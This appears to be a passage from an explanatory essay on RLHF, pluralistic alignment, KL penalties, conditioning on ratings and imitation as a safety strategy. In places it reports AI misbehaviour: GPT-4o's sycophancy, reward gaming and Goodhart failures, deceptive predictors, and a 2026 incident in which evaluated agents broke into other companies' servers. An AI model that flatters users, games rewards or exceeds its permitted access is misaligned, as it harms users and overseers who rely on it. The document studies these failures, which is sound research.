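| Answer | Against short | Against medium | Against long | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
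| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The medium answer gets the highest reward. The reward model predicts that 58% of raters will prefer it to the short answer, but only 40% do. A model optimized without a penalty would always give the medium answer.

Putting the medium answer first may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that Borda favours broadly acceptable answers over polarizing ones, and that critics think it rewards blandness. Many developers instead record only the majority's verdict on each pair before fitting the reward. The fitted reward then ranks answers by the number of pairs they win, which would put the short answer first.

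The Borda count also depends on which answers are compared. If the pool contained four nearly identical short answers, each would win 54% of its comparisons on average and the medium answer would win 52%. The short answer would then have the highest reward, even though nobody's opinion had changed. The pool usually comes from a model that has learned how often people give each answer, so an answer's frequency can affect its measured merit.

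Raters can also exploit the rule. If those who want the short answer pretended to like the medium answer least, the medium answer's Borda count would fall to 40%, and the short answer would win with 60%.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of the raters have high incomes and find information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, slightly annoying, while poorer students benefit greatly from it. If 80% of users lose 1 point from seeing the information and 20% gain 20 points, the average gain is 3.2 points, but the reward model learns to score answers higher without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone.

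### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to take account of disagreement. A model with Overton pluralism presents all the reasonable views in one response. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. A model with steerable pluralism faithfully adopts a perspective when asked. A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

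Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate three kinds of pluralism with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions, and 20% want to keep the present rules. A model with Overton pluralism would describe all three positions. A model with steerable pluralism could argue from the standpoint of people with limited mobility if the user asked. A model with distributional pluralism would recommend a broad expansion to 50% of its users, an expansion with exemptions to 30%, and no change to the other 20%.

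Likelihood training aims directly at distributional pluralism. It is less suited to Overton pluralism because, as Sorensen (2025) observes in *Pluralistic Alignment*, people on the internet seldom answer a question by setting out every reasonable view. Reward optimization can encourage such answers if raters like them. Overton pluralism is compatible with a complete collapse of diversity between responses, since a model could give every user the same overview. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to write such overviews.

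Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and a careless decision can give a fringe view the same standing as a well-supported one. Steerable pluralism similarly requires someone to decide which perspectives to allow, and a model asked to speak for a group may stereotype it.

### The case against proportional answers

If a model gives answers in the proportions in which people disagree, chance decides which advice each user gets. The proportions appear only across all users, so one resident in five would hear that the city should keep its present rules, with no sign that most others got a different answer. Asking one friend also leaves the advice to chance, but people know that a friend speaks for one person, whereas they may take a chatbot's answer for a considered judgement.

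A model that matches a population also reproduces its errors and cruelty. If 30% of people believe a myth about vaccines, the model repeats it to 30% of those who ask. Santurkar and colleagues warn that a closer match is not always better, and give racist views as an example of what a model should not match. Sorensen and colleagues accept the objection and suggest excluding unreasonable answers first. Frequency would then determine only the shares of the answers judged reasonable.

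It is also unclear whose proportions to match. The candidates include people who write on the internet, the raters, a country's adults and the model's own users, and these groups can disagree sharply. A model can also match a large population without matching the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size, one of which chooses an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the combined rate of 50%. For most open-ended questions, nobody has measured how often any population gives each answer.

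### What proportional answers are good for

Reproducing the proportions is most clearly useful for simulation. Researchers who test a questionnaire on a model before paying for a real survey want the errors and unpopular opinions included, and they know which population they mean. It doesn't matter that each answer is a random draw, because they look at all the draws together. If they only need percentages, the results of Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest asking a strong post-trained model to state them. Researchers need to sample when they want individual responses, such as interview transcripts, or simulated people who interact. Either way, they would have to check the results against real people, since Huang and colleagues found that models disagree about which airports, restaurants and consumer products people choose.

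Defenders also appeal to fairness. When a population splits 51 to 49, a model that always sides with the majority gives almost half of the people no influence. The problem is worse when a chatbot has many users, because they all receive advice that favors the same side. Xiao and colleagues add that proportions can matter for practical decisions. For example, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether its customers are split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80.

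Many of these benefits do not require a lottery. A model could tell everyone that about half of residents favour a broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change. Sorensen and colleagues suggest reporting the support for each view to avoid false balance. This includes minority views in every conversation, and post-trained models are better at stating percentages than at sampling from them. Reporting percentages does not help when a system has to act, for example by ordering one of the two dishes.

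### Proportional and social-choice objectives

Random dictatorship, a procedure from social choice theory (the study of voting rules), picks a person at random and adopts that person's favourite answer. Each answer's probability therefore equals the share of people who rank it first. Nobody can gain by lying about their favourite, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses the procedure as its main example of a rule with this property.

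Nash learning from human feedback, a well-known alternative to RLHF, does not reproduce the proportions in which people disagree. It drops the single reward score and looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote. If the preferences of three equal groups form a cycle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, it gives each answer a third of the time. But with two answers and a 51/49 split, it always gives the majority's answer, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out.

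Kim and colleagues want each answer's probability to be at least some fraction of the share of people who rank it first. But pairwise comparisons may not reveal these shares. Suppose half of a city's residents rank a broad expansion first, exemptions second and no change last, and the other half have the opposite ranking. Every pair of options then splits 50/50. In a second city, half rank exemptions first, expansion second and no change last, and the other half have the opposite ranking. Every pair again splits 50/50, so the comparison data are identical, even though exemptions are nobody's first choice in the first city and the first choice of half the residents in the second.

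Comparisons still limit what the shares can be. Everyone who ranks an answer first prefers it to each of the others, so its share cannot exceed the lowest percentage it receives in any pairwise comparison. In the example with short, medium and long answers, these limits are 60%, 40% and zero, which add up to 100%, so they must be the actual shares. Kim and colleagues work out which shares are consistent with the comparisons and choose a model's proportions to fit them. Their method also has a setting that moves the result towards an answer that beats every other in a majority vote, if there is one.

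Developers might want such a setting because choosing policies in proportion to first choices ignores compromises. Suppose residents of the first city value their favourite policy at 10, exemptions at 9 and their least favourite at 0. A lottery over favourites never selects exemptions and gives residents an average of 5, while exemptions would give everyone 9.

A developer who wants a model to reproduce people's proportions can avoid the problem with pairwise data by asking people for their own answers. Sorensen's lecture describes Spectrum Tuning, which collects many datasets where people's answers vary and fine-tunes a model on those answers by likelihood. It brought models' proportions closer to people's, as fine-tuning on survey responses did in the experiments with collision ratios. Both methods return to forward KL after post-training, with a population the developer has deliberately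 chosen.

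## Should an aligned system choose the best answer or sample as people would?

Giving each answer as often as people do is easiest to defend when people disagree and no answer is clearly best. When one answer is clearly best, researchers dispute whether a model should always give it or give it only as often as people do. AI safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano argued about this in 2022. Christiano had worked on RLHF at OpenAI.

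### Korbak's claim about a perfect reward

The argument began with a 2022 blog post, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, which Korbak based on the paper with Perez and Buckley. Korbak imagines a reward that perfectly captures human preferences over all possible texts, with one text scoring highest. He says we wouldn't want a model that writes only that text, even if it is the best one. In his view, a language model should capture a varied distribution of text, whereas reinforcement learning treats it as a policy, which picks the optimal action.

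Better exploration during training would not prevent this kind of collapse because, as Korbak wrote in a reply to a comment, "the optimal policy itself is the problem."

The post illustrates collapse with a model that earned a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. The model ended up writing a narrow set of texts that mentioned Paris as often as possible, although one mention was enough. This example doesn't quite support the claim, because countless sentences earn the full reward, so a model could maximize it and still write varied texts. The narrowing must have come from how training proceeded, as in the experiment where models had to pick 1 or 2.

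In the comments on the post, Christiano agreed that defining a target and reaching it are separate problems, but disagreed about the target. Christiano argued that the best action is not random, so a model should often end up with no randomness and give the answer that looks best given its beliefs. If users want variety, the reward should include it. Christiano saw closeness to web text as a shortcut, and valued the KL penalty for the practical reasons that it keeps the model exploring and slows its changes so that the reward model can keep up.

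Hubinger objected that this assumes people will eventually give good feedback even on complex matters, such as whether a model is telling the truth. If they never can, staying close to existing data is an important protection against optimizing for their mistakes. Hubinger added that staying close to the data is also right in itself for anyone who wants a model that predicts the world well, because feedback then only selects among things the model already predicts.

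Korbak suggested that web text may already be roughly aligned with human preferences, so the reward only has to adjust the learned distribution slightly. In the end, Korbak thought the dispute was mostly "a philosophical difference" over whether a language model should be a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts.

If the reward is perfect, Christiano has the better argument. Sampling among answers cannot give a higher expected reward than always choosing the best one. Anyone who still prefers sampling must therefore care about something the reward omits, such as what the user has already read, which means the reward is not perfect.

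### A maze, a forecast and ten drafts

One commenter gave the example of a maze with a single shortest path. Suppose the maze has three paths of 20, 24 and 30 steps, and people choose them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. A model that samples as people do takes 23.2 steps on average, which is 3.2 more than the shortest path, and the extra steps bring no benefit.

The commenter contrasted the maze with the weather, which is so hard to predict that a forecaster should give a distribution. But uncertainty is not a reason to answer at random. If the chance of rain is 70%, "a 70% chance of rain" states the distribution and is the best answer every time. A forecaster who can only say "rain" or "dry" is right 70% of the time by always saying "rain", but only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) by saying "rain" on a random 70% of days and "dry" on the rest.

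Randomness helps when several copies of a model work at once and cannot see one another's output. Suppose ten copies each draft an advertisement for a client who will like only one of three styles, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. People who write advertisements use these styles 90%, 9% and 1% of the time.

| How the copies choose a style | Chance that the client likes at least one draft |
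|---|---|
| All use the style most likely to please | 50% |
| Each samples in human proportions (90/9/1) | 70% |
| Each samples by the client's likely taste (50/30/20) | 97% |
| Each samples the three styles equally | 98% |
| One copy writes three drafts and avoids repeating a style | 100% |

Sampling as people do is better than giving the single best answer ten times, but it is the weakest of the methods that produce variety. This supports Christiano, who saw no reason to think that staying close to web text is a particularly good way to get ten varied drafts. A better objective would be for each new attempt to solve the problem, given that the earlier ones failed.

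An objective that rewards diversity is hard to write. Someone has to define when two drafts differ in substance rather than only in wording, and a model trained to score well may produce differences that no client cares about. Christiano acknowledged that rewarding diversity poses challenges in the short run. Sampling from a model of human text gives some variety without anyone having to define it.

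Korbak's position is also weaker for agents. When a commenter asked about models that query a search engine or talk with a person, Korbak replied that such a model has a separate distribution over actions for each situation, and that each distribution may collapse to a single best action, which is arguably what one wants in reinforcement learning. Korbak's position still applied to a conversational system that serves as a store of knowledge and common sense. Language models are used as agents much more now than in 2022, so this concession covers more of their use.

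### An unreliable judge

Hubinger's argument does not depend on the reward being perfect, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in 2025 shows why that matters. *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book summarizes OpenAI's account of how the model became sycophantic. An update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the main rewards. The new version did well on standard tests, and users in a trial preferred it. Expert testers said it "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release. Trial users liked flattery for the same reason as the users who had supplied the ratings, so their approval could not reveal the error.

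Staying near the reference model would have been only a partial defence against flattery, because the reference model already flatters fairly often. Hubinger's argument is stronger for harmful actions that people almost never take. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* gives the example of rescuing a grandmother from a burning building. Blowing up the building would get her out quickly, and could earn a high reward if the reward depends only on speed. A model that initially treats this as a bad action, and changes only gradually, will generally not do it unless similar actions have succeeded before.

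The post also notes that this protection is limited, because making an action less likely does not make it impossible, and a small change in the probabilities of actions can greatly change what happens in the world. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* adds that someone who watches only a model's actions may be unable to tell whether it is exploiting extreme errors in the reward or matching the reference model.

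Even where staying close to the human distribution helps, whether the model should sample is a separate question. With a KL penalty, sampling can earn a given reward with the least divergence from that distribution. In the four-answer example, a model that always gives the good answer B scores 2 with a KL divergence of 1.20. A model that samples from the reward-tilted distribution at β = 1 scores slightly more, 2.03, with a divergence of only 0.30.

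The mixture is not necessarily safer. A model that always gives B is giving an answer that people give 30% of the time. Its KL divergence is large only because it has dropped the other answers, including the harmful one. A developer worried only about strange outputs could limit how much more often the model gives any answer than people do, as a quantilizer does. A limit of 3.4 times would permit always giving B. Hubinger's point about bad feedback is therefore a good reason to restrict a model to answers people give, but a weaker reason to match how often people give them.

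### Asking for highly rated text

Conditioning uses ratings without training a model to maximize them. Developers put a rating before each piece of text and train the model by ordinary likelihood on the whole collection, good and bad. The model learns what kind of text follows each rating, so developers can then supply a high rating and let it continue. Robotics researchers use the same idea in decision transformers, which learn to predict the actions that follow a given level of reward.

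If a perfectly trained model sees the label "good", Bayes' rule gives its distribution:

π(y | good) = p(y) · P(good | y) / P(good)

Here p is the human distribution and P(good | y) is the chance that a rater calls answer y good. The chances in the table are invented.

| Answer | Share of people | Chance of the label "good" | Share when asked for "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (common, mediocre) | 60% | 20% | 29% |
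| B (good) | 30% | 70% | 51% |
| C (rare, excellent) | 9% | 90% | 20% |
| D (rare, harmful) | 1% | 5% | 0.1% |

The last column is also a reward-tilted distribution, with log P(good | y) as the reward and β = 1. Conditioning therefore has the same kind of target as penalized reward optimization, but fits it by minimizing forward KL. Imitating people and optimizing their judgements thus differ less sharply than the 2022 dispute might suggest.

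Because 41% of human answers earn the label, conditioning on it can make an answer at most 1/0.41, or about 2.4, times as common as it is among people. Even if raters wrongly called D good 90% of the time, its share would rise only from 1% to 2%. Conditioning on a score that people regularly reach works much like quantilization, and a developer with a finer scale can choose how high a score to require.

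The protection weakens as the requested score rises, just as it does when a quantilizer keeps a smaller fraction of answers. If no human answer has earned the score, Bayes' rule does not define a distribution over answers, and the output depends on how the network extrapolates.

### Pretraining with ratings

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied conditioning from the start of training. They trained 124-million-parameter models, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.3 billion tokens. Automatic scorers replaced human raters in three tasks: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and following a style guide for Python code. They put one of two markers before each sentence or line of code, depending on whether its score reached a threshold.

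They compared this with ordinary likelihood training and several alternatives. Filtering discarded documents with low average scores. Unlikelihood training raised the probability of good segments and lowered the probability of each token in bad ones. Reward-weighted regression multiplied each segment's log-likelihood by exp(reward/β), which amounts to fitting a reward-tilted version of the data by forward KL. Another method subtracted an estimate of the expected reward before weighting.

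At the end of training, the researchers gave the conditioned model the "good" marker and sampled 4,096 texts. According to Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), on the first two tasks they also set the probability of both markers to zero during sampling, so the model could not switch to "bad" partway through. The average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary likelihood training, and was still falling when training ended.

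Korbak and colleagues also measured the forward KL from GPT-3, as a rough guide to general ability. Conditional training was the only method that no alternative beat on both measures at once on any of the three tasks, though filtering produced better-styled Python than conditional training did. Conditional training also matched ordinary training on standard language tests, which suggests the model had learned something useful from the bad text without imitating it when asked for good text.

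Conditional training reduced toxicity much less when the researchers applied it only as fine-tuning, for 330 million or 1.6 billion tokens after ordinary pretraining, than when they used it during pretraining. They conclude that it is better for a model not to learn a bad behaviour as its own than to learn it and then try to unlearn it.

These experiments are good evidence that the mechanism works, but the models were tiny even for 2023. The researchers also scored the results with the same programs that had labelled the training data. A toxic text that the scorer missed would have received the "good" marker in training and a good result in the test. The three tasks mostly test whether a model avoids undesirable text, and a model can avoid offensive text without getting better at hard problems.

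Conditioning did slightly increase forward KL from GPT-3. The thesis conjectures that this is because GPT-3's text contains no markers, which makes it unfamiliar to a model that has always seen them. Another concern is the expense of labeling an entire pretraining corpus, but a small reward model could do this for a fraction of the cost of pretraining, and developers could reuse the labels in later runs.

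### Does conditioning preserve variety?

Supporters of conditioning on ratings argue that it keeps more variety than RLHF. A conditioned model still has to predict the whole range of text with a given rating, whereas a model optimized with a weak penalty drops whatever scores slightly lower. They concede that conditioning usually performs somewhat worse, because modelling every kind of answer is harder than learning to produce a good one.

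A critic of this argument pointed to text-davinci-002, a 2022 model that OpenAI fine-tuned by supervised learning on outputs that reviewers rated highly, without reinforcement learning. It still seemed to show mode collapse, with habits such as favouring 97 when asked for a random number, which people at first blamed on RLHF. If supervised learning on good samples preserves variety, this model should have been much more varied than its successor, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF.

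The example is a fair warning but not a direct test of conditioning, because OpenAI showed the model only highly rated outputs, many of them written by models, and did not teach it to distinguish good text from bad. Repeating that process can narrow a model without any reinforcement learning. Suppose developers draw answers from a model, keep those that a rater calls good, retrain the model on them, and repeat. Each round multiplies an answer's share by its chance of approval, and the shares are then rescaled to total 100%. With the chances in the table, the shares are 29% A, 51% B and 20% C after one round, and about 0% A, 21% B and 79% C after ten. Too many passes over a small dataset could also narrow a model, and the critic thought some such effect more likely.

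*SuperHF* (2023) is further evidence that supervised learning is not enough by itself. The method repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own top-rated samples, and it needed a KL penalty to keep the model from gaming the reward. The researchers detected this gaming by measuring how similar the model's outputs had become to one another. The penalty lowered the reward somewhat but greatly reduced the gaming.

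Another objection is that nobody can be sure what a model has learned to associate with a rating. It may associate "good" with text that is true, text by a confident writer, or text by someone who wants to please a rater. These coincide in most of the training data, so any of them would predict the ratings well. A reward model has the same ambiguity, and describing the method as conditioning does not remove it.

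### Imitation as a safety strategy

Some researchers see imitation itself as a safety measure. A model that does only what people would do inherits aims that people already act on, including many that nobody has written into a reward. For example, a person asked to fetch coffee does not push others out of the way, and a model that imitates people learns not to do so either. When imitation goes wrong, changing the examples is a simple remedy, at least in principle.

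In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) argued that this probably doesn't make imitation or conditioning safer than RLHF when comparing equally useful models, which is the relevant comparison. Christiano also called the question complicated and expected the differences to be small.

In the comments on the post, one researcher replied that a pretrained model's main safety advantage is that it approximates the real world. If raters make it more polite, it instead predicts a world in which conversations are nicer, and this change may affect its other behaviour in ways nobody can foresee. Christiano answered that most of the changes people complained about appear after supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. Christiano did not see why predicting human demonstrators in a laboratory should lack a safety property that predicting internet text has, and added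 that asking a web-text model what action would lead to some result could be much more dangerous than either kind of prediction.

Another commenter compared two models that behave identically: an accurate predictor that has predicted a deceptive person, and a model that learned to deceive because deception earned a reward. The commenter expected the predictor to be easier to inspect, since nothing in its training rewards hiding how it works. Christiano asked what this difference would be in practice, and suspected that the argument treated the models too much like people.

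Christiano did accept a simpler argument for imitation, which is that an imitator will not deliberately do what its demonstrator wouldn't, whereas a model trained on rewards may find creative and harmful ways to earn them. That description fits a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, during an evaluation, broke into servers belonging to other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By some accounts of a later talk by OpenAI staff, the agents had already learned during reinforcement learning to break into servers outside their task.

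A more fundamental doubt about imitation is whether copying good behaviour produces good aims. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, compares an imitator to an actress who plays a drunk without being drunk. The pessimist argues that predicting what nice people do is different from being nice, and that the difference could appear in situations unlike those in training. The optimist replies that it doesn't matter whether the actress is drunk if she always stays in character. Networks trained on part of an addition table have learned a method of addition that works on the rest, so learning from examples can produce more than a superficial resemblance.

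The optimist also notes that image classifiers can learn to read digits when each correct label comes with twenty random ones. If the random labels are spread evenly over ten digits, the correct digit gets three of every 21 labels and each wrong digit gets two, so the correct digit is still the most common label. This is reassuring about careless raters, but not about raters who share a bias. The dialogue's pessimist similarly argues that a capable model would learn to predict what raters approve of, including their mistakes.

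Imitation is also only as safe as what the model imitates. Developers often fine-tune on text from other models, and a model trained to copy a ruthless optimizer's outputs can become ruthless too, even if its only objective is to maximize likelihood.

### The limit of imitation

Developers moved beyond imitation mainly because it does not reliably produce abilities greater than those of the people imitated. A perfect imitator of the four answers scores 1.42 on average, the same as the humans. It can still do better than any one person by combining what different people know, and a developer can draw many answers and keep the best. With 25 draws, at least one is the excellent answer C 91% of the time. Choosing the best answer requires a judge who can recognize C, so bad feedback is a problem here too.

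Drawing many samples also soon becomes impractical. Reinforcement learning can easily find texts with a probability of about e⁻³⁰ under the original model. Finding one such text by sampling from that model would take about ten trillion attempts.

In early 2023, Christiano wrote that imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF, and thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that such dialogues would have been hard to produce and that RLHF gives finer control over what a chatbot says.

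The gap grew once developers began to reward models for solutions that a program could check. Training was mostly imitative until mid-2024. OpenAI's o1 and the reasoning models that followed relied much more on reinforcement learning and solved problems that earlier models could not. People who regard imitation as the safest way to train a language model generally accept that companies moved away from it for this reason. Christiano's comparison at equal usefulness is now harder to make because no purely imitative model is as useful as the best models trained with rewards.

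### Evidence that would count against each view

If equally capable models behaved differently depending on how they were trained, that would count against Christiano's view that the differences in safety are small. Researchers could train one model with rewards and another by conditioning on the same ratings, stop when both solve the same share of a set of tasks, and then test them on tasks where cheating is possible but hard to detect. If the model trained with rewards cheated far more often, that would be evidence that staying close to human text improves safety and is not just a shortcut. The Hugging Face incident doesn't settle the question because there was no equally capable imitator for comparison.

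Hubinger thinks the crucial question is whether feedback on hard questions can become good enough. Researchers could test this with questions whose answers they know but the judges don't, optimizing a model strongly for the judges' approval with no penalty. If accuracy kept rising with approval, even on the hardest questions, there would be less reason to stay close to existing data. If approval rose while accuracy fell, that would count against Christiano's plan to state what we want and optimize it.

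Korbak's claim is partly about what a language model is for, so no experiment could refute it completely. But it also implies that users lose something when a model always gives its best answer. Suppose people spent months using such a model, whose reward took account of what they had already seen. If they missed nothing that a more varied model gave them, the claim would matter much less in practice. It would gain support if every attempt to reward variety produced differences that nobody wanted.

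The dispute over conditioning is the easiest to test. One supporter admitted that they had never seen anyone test whether models conditioned on high ratings collapse, even in a narrow domain such as chess, and agreed that a test would be useful. If a conditioned model were as narrow as one trained by reinforcement learning on the same ratings, the supporters would lose their main argument. If it stayed much more varied at the same quality, the critic could no longer use text-davinci-002 as evidence of what conditioning does.
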